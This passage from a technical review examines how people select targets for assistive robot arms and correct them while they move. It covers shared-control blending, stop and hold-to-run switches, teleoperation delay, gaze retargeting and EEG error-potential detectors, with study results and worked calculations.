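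*ManipScope* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested this in simulation with 12 learned policies. In scenes where the robot had to pick one object from several, 84.6% of the failures involved moving a wrong object. A further test checked whether the policies were responding to the instruction at all, by keeping the starting scene fixed and naming each object in turn as the target. The ten policies suitable for this test obeyed every version of the instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting scenes, whereas picking an object at random would have achieved 16%. They did worse than chance because in 68% of the scenes they moved the same object whatever the instruction named. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 obeyed every version in 44 of 50 scenes, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

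A high success rate can hide this failure. The policies usually went for the smaller block, so they succeeded in 77% of attempts when the instruction was for that block, but in only 1.2% when it was for a block on a plate. A user who asks for his cup every morning might always get it, and discover only when he asks for the vase that his requests haven't affected what the arm does.

The training data seems to be the cause. The policies had learned from demonstrations of block tasks in which the instruction never had to distinguish one block from another. In three of these tasks, the object the policies preferred was the one handled first in the demonstrations. Two policies trained on the same data still learned to follow instructions about colour, and other data might well produce better policies. Supplying the target separately also helped. When an AI agent selected the object and one of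 the policies only carried out the movement, the policy followed every version of the instruction in 7, 6 and 3 of 10 starting scenes in three tests, compared with none when it worked alone. A gaze selection that gives the robot a definite object could help in the same way, although 3 out of 10 is still a poor result.

A robot can go to the right object and still fail to handle it. *Labference* (2026) tested AI models on robotic laboratory work. In one set of ten trials, the robot selected the correct weight every time but completed the task only eight times, because the weight sometimes slipped or fell from its grasp. *ManipScope* includes a separate study of 315 attempts, and in 16% of them the robot touched the right object first but did not finish the task.

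Other systems carry out choices reliably. In *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation* (2025), three people selected and confirmed objects with brain signals, and a real robot arm then grasped them in 97.2% of attempts. The only failure came from a misread brain signal. Choosing and confirming took 15 seconds on average, as long as the movement, and participants rated the mental demand at 82 out of 100.

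Users can trust the robot to do what they intended when its software has an exact position and the task leaves room for small errors. They have much less reason to trust it when a learned policy has to interpret an instruction or when the object is awkward to grip. If the robot fails, the user has to notice and correct it, and the lunar results suggest that the user may not be watching the gripper.

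### When people and software take turns

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a person can improve an unreliable policy's success rate. Thirteen able-bodied people used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam. The policy alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts, and people steering with a gamepad succeeded in 34.5%. When the policy moved the arm by default and the person could take over at any moment, success rose to 77.4%. The person was in control 44% of the time, so this was shared control and required far more input than choosing a target.

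Disabled users also did better with automation. In Styler, Deng and colleagues' *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (2025), 12 people used a robotic arm to get a drink and to prepare popcorn for the microwave. In the assisted mode, the user steered the arm towards an object with a joystick until the arm's wrist camera recognised a printed tag. A circle then appeared on a touchscreen, and when the user tapped it, the software did the fine alignment.

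This division of labour reverses the handover that He and colleagues propose, and here automation improved precision. With the joystick alone, users opened a cabinet door in 39% of attempts, because they had to turn the gripper's wrist while moving the arm along a curve. With assistance, they succeeded in over 90%. The success rate for pouring popcorn kernels into a jug also rose, from 78% to over 90%. The wrist camera could measure the object's position from close up, while some users could not lean over to see the jug properly. In the lunar experiment, the operator had the better view and the arm moved to a fixed point. Whether delegation reduces precision therefore depends largely on whether the person or the robot is better able to see and correct the error in the last few centimetres.

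The assisted mode opened the microwave in 83% of attempts, whereas the joystick succeeded in over 90%. In two of the assisted mode's four failures, users grew impatient and interrupted the alignment, so the arm pushed the button off-centre. In another, the software planned a path that would have hit the table, and in the last, bright sunlight made the tag hard to read.

Controlling a robot in a home is harder still. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), a man controlled a mobile robot during a 12-day study through electrodes on his forearms, which picked up faint muscle signals. He could steer the robot himself or name an object and let the robot help with alignment. Assistance made the time to fetch a drink much more consistent. With the robot out of his sight in another room, fetching a can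 took about 517 seconds with assistance and 738 without, though this compares two trials with one. For nearby objects, he was sometimes just as fast without assistance.

Once, he asked for a lid and the software mistook the cup for the lid. Partly because of this error, that attempt took 1.25 minutes longer than steering by hand. Over the following days, he learned to put objects where the camera could see them and to use more specific names, such as "cup with lid". Whether a robot does what the user meant depends partly on how well the user knows the mistakes it tends to make.

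### What users prefer

People do not always prefer the mode that works better.

| Study and users | Workload, manual | Workload, with automation | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styler and colleagues, 12 wheelchair users | 40.4 (drink), 50.4 (popcorn) | 22.5 (drink), 24.6 (popcorn) | 6 automation, 5 manual, 1 undecided |
| Zhou and colleagues, 13 able-bodied users | 53.8 | 36.2 to 41.2 | All 13 ranked a form of automation first |
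| Zhou and colleagues, one man with quadriplegia | 27.5 | 36.7 to 44.2 | Manual |

The figures for the wheelchair users are medians, and those for the able-bodied users are means. In Styler and colleagues' trial, participants who preferred automation said it spared them from thinking through every step, which mattered most when they were tired. Those who preferred the joystick felt more in control and could rely on it when the software failed to find a path. Several wanted to get better at steering and tried to beat the automation's times. All the participants were new to robot arms and tried the assisted mode first, so practice may have favored the joystick results.

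The man with quadriplegia in Zhou and colleagues' study was a very experienced robot user. With assistance he finished real tasks 15.5% faster and succeeded just as often, but he still ranked manual control first. Zhou and colleagues think this is because of his skill, since he found steering much less demanding than other participants did. He had also received no training with the assistance and did not know which version was active, so the arm may have been hard for him to predict. He may be the same man who took part in the home study, since the two projects share a university and several researchers and their descriptions of the participants nearly match. The two studies therefore may not be independent evidence.

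*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) reviews an older study that had a similar result. People with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm for three weeks, and those who controlled it manually were more satisfied on average than those with full automation, although manual control took more effort.

Collier and colleagues' own experiment helps to separate the feeling of control from actual control. Twenty-four people from the general population steered an arm towards objects while software blended their command with its own:

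*output* = α × *robot's command* + (1 − α) × *user's command*

The user determined the direction of movement at α = 0, and the software determined it at α = 1. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths and participants felt less in control of it, even though they kept the most important power of oversight, the ability to stop it. The arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, so they could stop it by letting go, even at α = 1.

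The users of the brain-signal arm, by contrast, rated their sense of control at 6 out of 7, even though they only chose and confirmed objects. This may be because, according to one theory that Collier and colleagues discuss, people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they expected. Someone pushing a joystick to the left expects the arm to go left, while someone who has confirmed a cup expects only that the arm will fetch it. If the theory is right, users can feel fully in control of an arm they cannot stop, so such ratings are poor evidence of oversight.

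Preferences still matter because an assistive arm doesn't help if it goes unused, and Fischer-Janzen and colleagues note that high mental workload is one reason people abandon assistive devices. Some of Styler and colleagues' participants wanted to steer the arm close to an object themselves and leave the tedious part to the software, but this requires a user who can steer. A man with an eye tracker and one head switch depends on the automation for the whole movement, and if the arm starts to tip his cup, he has to correct it with the same switch.

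## Correcting a robot that is already moving

Suppose a man in a wheelchair has confirmed a cup as the robot arm's target, but the arm swings towards a vase. He can stop it only with his head switch. The same switch can start and stop the arm if the software reads a press as "go" when the arm is still and "stop" when it is moving. But the arm keeps moving while he notices the problem, presses the switch and waits for it to halt, so it may hit the vase before it stops.

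### How long a correction takes

The *correction window* is the time between the first visible sign that a robot is going wrong and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. A correction works only if

*time to notice* + *select* + *confirm* + *transmit* + *stop* < *correction window*

The table compares a new gaze selection with a stop button for an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second. The times are illustrative and are for a user who is already watching the arm.

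| Step | New gaze selection | Stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 0.70 s | 0.70 s |
| Select a new target, or press stop | 1.00 s | 0.20 s |
| Confirm | 0.50 s | none |
| Transmit the command | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Arm halts or changes course | 0.40 s | 0.40 s |
| Total | 2.65 s | 1.35 s |
| Distance travelled | 66 cm | 34 cm |

If the vase is 50 centimetres away when the arm turns towards it, the window is 2 seconds. Pressing the stop button halts the arm 16 centimetres short of the vase, but a new selection comes too late. These distances are slightly pessimistic because they assume that the arm moves at full speed until it stops. An arm that braked evenly over the last 0.4 seconds would travel 5 centimetres less.

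Noticing the error is the least certain step. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) covers two studies in which people reacted to a robot's errors within a second on average. But if corrections take 1.35 seconds on average, about half of them will miss a 1.35-second window, so the window has to be long enough for slow responses too. The user may also be looking elsewhere. Operators of the simulated lunar arm directed only 8% of their gaze at the gripper when it moved by itself.

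The machine's share of the delay is easier to reduce. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes a robot that stops when cameras detect a person in a high-risk zone. The paper uses 400 milliseconds as the reference time for stopping the robot by cutting its power. When a control loop held the arm in position instead, the robot stopped in under 86 milliseconds on average, measured from when the system sent the warning. With a stop that fast, the button's total in the table would fall to about 1.04 seconds. The person would account for 0.9 seconds of that, so better brakes could save little more.

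*Somatic Safety* (2025) transcribes a video of an operator stopping a robot arm during a workshop where dancers moved alongside the arms. The operator stood with her hand over a red button. At 27 seconds, the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards a dancer's legs. At 29 seconds, it came close to the dancer's left thigh, and the operator pressed the button, which shut off the power and froze the arm.

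She pressed about two seconds after the arm turned, even though her only job was to watch it and at least one other person had looked worried about it several seconds earlier. She may have deliberately waited until contact looked likely. She also said "sorry" afterwards, which suggests that people can feel awkward about interrupting a robot in company, and this awkwardness could delay them too.

### From a stop to a spoken instruction

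A correction with more information can better identify what is wrong, but it usually takes longer to give. A stop needs only one bit, as does a veto once the robot has announced its plan. The augmented-reality headset in the mug and plate experiment offered this kind of veto during a five-second countdown, although looking away requested the opposite action instead of cancelling.

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the user of a two-armed mobile robot a cleaner way to refuse what it proposes. While the user steers, a vision-language model works out in the background what they are trying to do. When several runs of the model agree, the robot says its guess aloud, and the user presses one key to accept it or another to refuse it and carry on steering. Strictly, this is a confirmation, because the robot waits for an answer, but refusing takes a single key press, just as a veto would.

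Specifying a new target takes more information, up to 3 bits for a choice among eight objects. *Gaze2Act*, discussed below, lets the user change the target while the robot is moving.

An *adjustment* specifies a direction and a size, and usually lasts as long as the user wants to influence the movement. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets a person push a robot arm off its planned course with a hand controller while the software keeps contributing to the movement. The corrected movements then become training data. After five rounds of corrections from two of the researchers, the robot succeeded on its own in 70% of attempts to put a can in a cupboard, compared with 40% when the person had taken over completely during each correction.

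Correcting the current error can therefore prevent or cause later ones, depending on the quality of the correction. In an almond-scooping task, the robot's success rate fell to zero after it was retrained on novices' complete takeovers. Novices' blended corrections improved the robot, but by less than the researchers' own.

Spoken instructions can express the most, including "not that way" and "more gently". In *Assistron* (2026), a spoken command starts the arm's reach, and the software asks the user to step in when the arm has to touch something, because that is where its model tends to fail. Speech suits the start of a movement better than its last few centimetres, because a three-word objection takes about a second to say and the software then has to interpret it.

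### Stop buttons and hold-to-run switches

An emergency stop and a *hold-to-run* switch both send one bit. An emergency stop lets the machine run until someone presses the button, but a hold-to-run switch lets it run only while someone keeps the switch pressed. If the user faints, drops the control or loses the connection, only the machine with the hold-to-run switch stops. Some hand-held hold-to-run switches also stop the machine if the user squeezes hard, because a startled person may clench their hand instead of opening it.

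Hold-to-run is the safer default, but it requires continuous effort. A man who works a switch with the side of his head might have to keep his neck turned for the whole movement, and a spasm could stop the arm halfway to his mouth. With an eye tracker, the arm could instead move only while he looks at it, which would also make him watch it. But one of the headsets that Chernysh and colleagues tested marked its readings as valid while the wearer's eyes were closed, so an arm that relied on those readings might keep moving after he closed his eyes.

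An emergency stop is more practical for him, but using a single switch for both "go" and "stop" is risky. If he presses it to stop the arm just after the arm has finished moving, the software may treat the press as permission for the next action. A short pause after each movement, during which the software ignores a "go", would remove most of this risk.

The designer also has to decide what "stop" does. Cutting the power works even if the control software has failed, but an arm without brakes may sag, and a gripper may drop what it is holding. Holding the arm in place under power avoids this but relies on the software. Neither is safe in every situation. An arm that freezes while pinning someone's hand keeps the hand trapped, and a fork stopped in front of someone's face is a hazard if they jerk forward. A driverless car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps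 going, and Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway for a similar reason.

Because one bit can trigger any response the designer has prepared, the switch could make the arm level the cup and then retrace its path. This doesn't require a faster channel, but the software must detect that the arm is holding a cup and that the way back is still clear. If the cup is already tipping, the robot has to balance it without human input, since the data-rate theorem rules out doing so through a few slow commands.

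### Delay on the link

Distance slows a correction because the picture reaches the operator late and the command reaches the robot late. Ferrell and Sheridan gave an average delay of 2.6 seconds for an arm on the Moon, which would raise the stop button's total time from 1.35 to 3.9 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 98 centimetres in that time. To keep its stopping distance at the 34 centimetres it would be without the delay, the arm would have to slow to about 9 centimetres per second.

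Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted a move-and-wait strategy without being told to. The strategy was regular enough that the time a job would take with delay could be predicted accurately from trials without delay.

Operators who move and wait keep each move short so that any error stays small, and they correct it during the pause rather than while the robot is moving. Supervisory control provides less of this protection because the robot makes one long move instead of many short ones. The designer can restore it by having the arm pause where an error would be serious, such as just before the gripper closes, but each pause adds one round-trip delay.

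The strategy also requires a task that allows pauses. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, people steered a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In the early trials they began alternating between moving and pausing, so the researchers imposed a pace and a time limit to prevent it.

Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) describe how network, processing and actuation delays add to a remote driver's reaction time. They apply an "act-and-wait" strategy on top of the driver's control to stabilise the vehicle. With the values in the table, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 13 metres in the 0.95 seconds before its brakes receive the command, which is a good reason to leave emergency braking to the car.

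Errors can be hard to notice even over a fast connection. In Aronson and Admoni's experiment, participants steered a robot arm from home, typically with a delay of 50 to 70 milliseconds. Few complained about the delay. Their main difficulty was judging depth through a single fixed camera, so they could easily miss that the gripper was about to close in front of a cup instead of around it.

### When the person and the software both steer

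In shared control, a person can correct the robot without stopping it, because their commands influence the movement throughout. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) showed that many existing systems amount to the weighted average that Collier and colleagues used, in which the software's command has weight α and the user's has weight 1 − α. The value of α usually rises with the software's confidence in its prediction of what the user wants.

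A confident wrong prediction can outweigh the user's input. Suppose the user pushes left as hard as the controls allow, at 10 centimetres per second, while the software commands the same speed to the right with α at 0.8. The arm moves right at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 centimetres per second. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes users who "fight" the assistance in this way.

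Averaging can also fail when both commands are sensible. If the user steers to the left of the vase and the software steers to the right, the averaged command drives the robot into it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the general point that blending two safe inputs can produce an unsafe path.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the effect of wrong predictions with eight students, who moved their own arms to guide a robot arm to one of two objects. A "timid" version of the software never took over fully, while an "aggressive" version took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the prediction was wrong. The researchers calculated that aggressive help saves time only if the software is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

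For comparison, the best model that Tay and colleagues tested misread the user's intention in 6% of table-top scenes and 27% of everyday ones. Software with similar error rates might be accurate enough to take control at a tidy table but not in an ordinary kitchen, though the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion.

They also proved that, except in contrived cases, the user can find a command that gets the arm moving again when the two inputs cancel out. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes, so it doesn't show that the user can save the vase. In the experiment, users generally escaped a wrong prediction by pushing against it, which lowered the software's confidence. Some users followed the aggressive software's movements without realising that they were not in control. They had no reason to object while the prediction was right, but they might be slow to notice a wrong one.

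### Goals that are not on the list

The software usually predicts the user's goal from a fixed list, which may not include what the user wants. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can make the software more confident instead of less. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one, so a goal that fits the user's movements poorly still gets a high probability if the others fit even worse.

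Suppose the list contains only the cup and the sugar bowl, but the user is steering towards the vase. The software calculates that someone who wanted the cup would make this movement 2% of the time, and someone who wanted the sugar bowl 0.1% of the time. If both were equally likely at first, the probability that the user wants the cup rises to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.001), or about 95%. A second such movement raises it to 99.8%. When Zurek and colleagues simulated a movement towards an unlisted goal, the probability assigned to a wrong goal quickly went to 1, and a blend based on that probability would have cut the user's share of control to zero.

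The proposed remedy is to measure how well the most likely goal explains the user's movement, regardless of how it compares with the other goals. The software estimates a number β for each goal, which is high when the user's path is close to the most efficient one for that goal. The user's share of control is 1/β for the most likely goal, capped at 100%. The user has a quarter of the control when β is 4, and all of it when β is 1 or below.

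Eleven people tried this with a simulated arm and a keyboard. For listed goals, it worked about as well as ordinary blending. For unlisted goals, it took less effort and produced smaller errors than ordinary blending, and was nearly indistinguishable from steering without help. Ordinary blending sometimes forced users to the wrong place and prevented them from pouring out a cup. Users could then teach the robot the missing goal with five demonstrations. But Zurek and colleagues warn that the software may mistake a very erratic user who wants a listed goal for someone who wants a new one. It might therefore stop helping a person who steers by noisy brain signals when they need help most.

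Other designs respond directly to disagreement between the person and the software. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes a brain-controlled arm that gives the user more control when their command differs strongly from the software's, so that they can override its guidance. Smith and colleagues' blend also gives the person more control when the two commands differ, when the software's confidence is low, or when the person pushes harder.

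With the adaptive blend, the arm took a median of 0.20 seconds from the start of a correction to roughly match the person's direction and speed. It took 0.15 seconds with a complete takeover and 1.15 seconds with a fixed 50/50 blend. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm travels about 24 centimetres further with the fixed blend than with the adaptive one before it matches the correction. These times come from a simulated coffee-making task with expert demonstrators, and a new user may take longer to push decisively.

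*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to keep adding new goals to the list as the scene changes, so "put food in the oven" appears once the user has opened the oven. If the user's movements fit none of the goals, the software stops helping. Even when its confidence in a goal is high, α is only 0.1, so in the earlier example the arm would move left at 8 centimetres per second, close to what the user asked for.

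Twelve people compared this system with plain steering, CASPER and SAPS, the blending method that Zhou and colleagues had tested on cup stacking. Eleven preferred the new system. It was about as fast and successful as plain steering, but users had to steer less. Users complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER kept interrupting with wrong guesses.

The ranking may be biased because each team tends to find its own system best. In Liu and colleagues' study of 13 people, CASPER succeeded in 89% of tasks and plain steering in 76%. Two older systems, which chose the object from the robot's position or the user's earlier commands, succeeded in 40% and 45%. Fu and colleagues ran CASPER with a different AI model, which may explain some of its wrong guesses. Both studies still found that help based on a wrong goal can be worse than no help.

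Most of these remedies return control to a user who can steer. The man with an eye tracker and a head switch provides no continuous command, so α is effectively 1 during the movement. If the software's list omits a napkin, he cannot steer the robot towards it or select it with his eyes or the switch. The operators of the lunar arm apparently had this problem with rocks that landed outside their squares. Users who cannot steer need a way to answer "none of these" and software that responds with different suggestions.

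### Giving the person more time

Designers can also lengthen the correction window by making the robot move in a way that reveals its goal early, which roboticists call *legible* motion. Suppose the cup and the sugar bowl are 8 centimetres apart and the gripper starts 60 centimetres away, halfway between them. If the gripper moves in a straight line, its paths to the two objects are only 4 centimetres apart at their halfway points. If the user needs that much separation to tell which object the arm is heading for, 1.2 seconds remain, which is too short for the stop button in the table. If the arm curves outwards and reaches the same separation after 15 centimetres, 1.8 seconds remain, which is enough.

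Experiments support the idea behind this, although they did not test curved paths. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* reports that people can react before an error fully unfolds if the robot deviates gradually. Users in Dragan and Srinivasa's study also welcomed help more when they could see that the robot had understood them.

A curved path is longer and may bring the arm closer to the vase. A *preview* avoids both problems by drawing the planned path on a screen or in a headset. A preview of the next two seconds of movement lets the user notice an error up to two seconds earlier, provided they look at it and the robot follows it. Learned policies make previews less reliable. The policy that Smith and colleagues used predicts 16 small steps, carries out 8 and then plans again, so the second half of any preview could change before the arm got there.

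The simplest way to gain time is to slow the arm down. At 0.1 metres per second, it travels 27 centimetres during a 2.65-second gaze correction, instead of 66. Slowing down for only the last 20 centimetres before a person or a fragile object adds 1.2 seconds to the movement. This makes slow approaches worthwhile for an assistive arm, although they require data on the person's location and don't help once a glass has started to fall.

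### Changing the target by gaze

*Gaze2Act* aims to let users correct a moving robot by selecting a new target. Kuangji Zuo, Gen Li and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University tested it on a humanoid robot controlled by a learned policy. The user wears gaze-tracking glasses, looks at an object and says a keyword. The software finds and outlines the same object in the robot's camera image, and also passes its position and appearance directly to the part of the policy that generates movements. It keeps tracking the object, so the policy receives the user's choice throughout the movement even though the user looked at the object only briefly.

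When the target stayed the same, the system succeeded in 83.5% of trials across 15 tasks, compared with 41.5% for the better of two systems that located the target from a verbal description. It was much less reliable when the user switched to another cup after the robot had started moving. The robot handed over the new cup in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 and 5 of 30 for the other two systems. With so few trials, its true success rate in this test could plausibly be anywhere between about 30% and 64%.

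Feeding the choice to the policy throughout the movement therefore restores some ability to correct the robot, but not enough to rely on to prevent harm. More than half of the switches failed, and the success count doesn't show how quickly the robot changed course when a switch succeeded. A user who sees the arm heading for the vase should still stop it before choosing again.

The keyword largely avoids the Midas-touch problem. Once the user has chosen a cup, they can watch the gripper or check the vase without redirecting the robot. In Aronson and Admoni's gaze-only condition, when the user looked at the wrong cup to avoid hitting it, the software inferred that they wanted it. *Gaze2Act* would probably fail in the same way if it dropped the keyword and tracked gaze continuously, and it acknowledges that a user's gaze may drift or explore. However, saying the keyword and waiting for the software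 to recognise it both use up part of the correction window.

The system also lets the user choose part of an object. Looking at different places on a cup made the robot either hand it over or pour from it, with success rates of 88% and 80%. The user therefore has some control over how the robot handles an object, which a plain menu of targets doesn't offer. But the software uses the gaze position on the object only until the gripper makes contact, partly because the gripper then hides the spot. If the gripper starts to crush a paper cup, looking at a different part of the cup won't loosen it. The user needs a stop command, and someone who can't speak also needs another trigger for choosing the target.

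## Reading disagreement from brain signals

A user who sees the gripper crushing his paper cup has to decide to stop the arm and then press a switch. His brain starts to respond to the mistake before he presses it. If electrodes on his scalp could pick up that response, software could stop or redirect the robot without waiting for a command.

The response is called the *error-related potential*, a change in scalp voltage that follows when a person perceives a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. Fava, Villani and Sabattini, in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, give the example of a user who tells a robotic gripper to close and sees it stay open. People produce the signal without training, whereas imagining a movement clearly enough to control an arm takes practice.

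### A few microvolts

The signal is a short series of dips and peaks, strongest over the front and middle of the head. After a person's own slip, the first dip comes at about 0.08 seconds and a larger peak follows between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, according to the review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026). The timing varies when a robot makes the mistake. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues, 2020) found the main peak a third of a second after a robot arm went wrong. *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Kumar, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) found a peak at 0.4 seconds and a dip at 0.6 seconds.

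The signal is also tiny, with an average peak in Kumar and colleagues' study of 3.4 microvolts after an error and 0.5 otherwise. Blinks and facial muscles produce much larger voltages, and the researchers discarded 36% of their recordings because of this interference. Averaging many recordings gives a clear curve, but a robot has to respond to a single recording.

### Two experiments at MIT

In 2017, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston University used the signal to control a real robot, as described in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*. Each participant sat half a metre from a two-armed robot called Baxter. A light showed whether the left or the right target was correct. Baxter chose a target at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and swung its arm sideways to show its choice. If the software detected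 an error signal, Baxter switched to the other target and its screen showed an embarrassed face.

A switch under Baxter's arm marked the instant the arm moved. The software then recorded 800 milliseconds of brain signals, filtered out noise and kept the signals from the nine electrodes over the middle of the head. It compared these with the average signals from earlier trials in which Baxter had been right or wrong, combined the results into one score, and reported an error if the score passed a threshold. The comparison took 10 to 30 milliseconds. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues set the threshold to favour catching errors over avoiding false alarms, because a missed error could injure someone.

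They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct action. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five people controlled Baxter live, and the analysis covers four of them. The AUC was only 0.65 even *offline*, when the software processed complete recordings afterwards, and it was lower *online*, while the robot was waiting for an answer.

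The offline accuracy was 64%. With two targets, Baxter ends up at the correct one exactly when the software classifies the brain signal correctly. Baxter's first choice was already right 70% of the time, so obeying the software at 64% accuracy would have made its final choices slightly worse. The experiment showed that a brain signal can redirect a robot within about a second, but not that it improves the robot's choices.

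When Baxter misread a participant, the participant often produced a second error signal, about twice as large as the first and more consistent between people. In offline analysis, the software recognised this second signal with 87% accuracy in trials where Baxter had abandoned a correct choice. A robot could use this signal to undo a false alarm. However, Baxter's face and direction also changed in those trials, so the software may have partly detected a response to the sudden change.

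A year later, DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues relied less on the brain signal in *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*. Seven untrained people watched Baxter carry a power drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. When the software detected an error signal, the robot only halted and asked for help. The person then bent their wrist one way or the other to move the selection left or right, and electrodes on the forearm detected the gesture. The person could also interrupt the robot with a gesture at any time.

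Baxter's own choices were right in 69.5% of trials, and the final choices, after any human corrections, were right in 97.3%. The muscle signals probably account for most of the improvement. Achanccaray and colleagues put the accuracy of the brain-signal detector at about 54%. The muscle detector missed about a third of left gestures, but people could simply repeat them, and it falsely reported a gesture only 17 times in five hours. DelPreto and colleagues did not test gestures alone, so the brain signal's contribution is unknown. Using the brain signal did not obviously save time. Corrections added 8.2 seconds to a trial when the brain-signal detector triggered them, and 5.6 seconds when the person just gestured.

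### Newer detectors

Kumar and colleagues worked with an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's arm when the wearer imagines reaching. When the software misread what the wearer was imagining, the exoskeleton stopped halfway or moved when the wearer wanted to rest. Most of these errors were real failures of control, whereas Baxter's were scripted. For each of eight healthy users, the researchers trained a detector on the other seven and tested it on the eighth. The mean AUC was 0.77, which suggests that a new patient might not need a long calibration session. The users controlled the exoskeleton live, but the researchers ran the error detection offline.

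Soriano-Segura and colleagues (2025) tested six people who walked on crutches in a leg exoskeleton. Wristbands vibrated just before the exoskeleton stopped, and a stop counted as an error if the person was in a zone where they were supposed to keep walking. A neural network caught 94% of these errors offline and raised a false alarm for 19% of the correct stops, with a range of 0% to 39% between people. Every error came while the person was relaxing, and every correct stop came while they were imagining stopping. The network may partly have learned to distinguish those two mental states, which would make the figures too favourable.

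All these detectors examined the signals around a known moment, such as when Baxter's arm moved, when the arm exoskeleton went wrong or when the wristbands vibrated. In a kitchen, a robot arm can go wrong at any moment, so the software has to keep checking. Lopes-Dias and colleagues' detector checked every 18 milliseconds while 16 people, eight of them with spinal cord injuries, steered a robot arm by moving their own hand. In 30% of trials, the robot arm stopped responding and rose 5 centimetres. The detector had been trained only on data from other people. To succeed, it had to raise an alarm within 1.5 seconds of the error and none before it.

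It succeeded in 47% of error trials for the injured participants and 56% for the others. It also raised at least one false alarm in 28% and 22% of correct trials, respectively. Each correct trial lasted about 2 seconds, so if false alarms come at random, there would be one every 6 to 8 seconds of movement. The robot ignored them during the experiment, so the results don't show how disruptive they would be. Four of the eight injured participants showed no clear error signal.

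*Advancing passive BCIs* (Pan, Zander and Klug, 2024) used a much stricter threshold. Its detector won a competition to spot moments when a powered arm brace briefly reversed direction. In the live round, three months after training and without recalibration, the detector caught 12 of 20 errors and raised 2 false alarms in 120 movements. Only one person took part in that round.

| Experiment | People | Result | Obtained |
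|---|---|---|---|
| Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, first signal | 4 | AUC 0.65 | Offline |
| Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, second signal after a correct first choice | 4 | 87% accuracy | Offline |
| DelPreto and colleagues | 7 | Correct targets up from 69.5% to 97.3%, with muscle signals | Online |
| Lopes-Dias and colleagues | 16 | 47% (injured) and 56% (uninjured) of error trials | Online |
| Pan and colleagues | 1 | 12 of 20 errors, 2 false alarms | Online |
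| Kumar and colleagues | 8 | AUC 0.77 | Offline |
| Soriano-Segura and colleagues, walking | 6 | 94% of errors, 19% false alarms | Offline |

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a robot arm gets 5% of its actions wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong actions (its *sensitivity*) and stays silent for 90% of the correct ones (its *specificity*). In 1,000 actions, 50 are wrong and the detector catches 40 of them. It also raises an alarm for 95 of the 950 correct actions. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, or about 30%. In general, if a share *p* of actions is wrong, the share of alarms that are real is

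*p* × *sensitivity* / [*p* × *sensitivity* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *specificity*)]

The same detector looks much better in a laboratory, where robots make more mistakes. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the researchers made the robot err in 20% to 35% of trials. *ERP-XTTN* (2026) uses two public datasets with errors in roughly 20% and 35% of trials. If 30% of the robot's actions were wrong, 77% of the alarms would be real, compared with 7% if only 1% of actions were wrong. Each alarm is therefore less likely to be real as the robot improves.

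Catching more errors doesn't solve this. If 5% of stops were wrong, only 21% of alarms would be real at the rates Soriano-Segura and colleagues measured for walking. Pan and colleagues' stricter detector would raise that to about 65%, but it would miss 20 of the 50 errors instead of 10.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how the robot responds to an alarm. The table uses the original example of 1,000 actions and 135 alarms.

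| Robot's response to an alarm | Wrong actions that remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50 | None |
| Switches to the other of two targets | 105 | 95 correct choices spoiled |
| Stops and asks | 10, if the user always answers correctly and in time | 95 needless questions |
| Slows down | 10 to 50, depending on how well the user uses the extra time | 95 needless delays |

Switching, as Baxter did in 2017, more than doubles the number of wrong actions. Asking a question can prevent most of them. Asking is worthwhile if a wrong action, such as spilling a drink, is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless question, and a spilled drink easily is. The threshold is 2.4 because there are 95 needless questions for every 40 useful ones.

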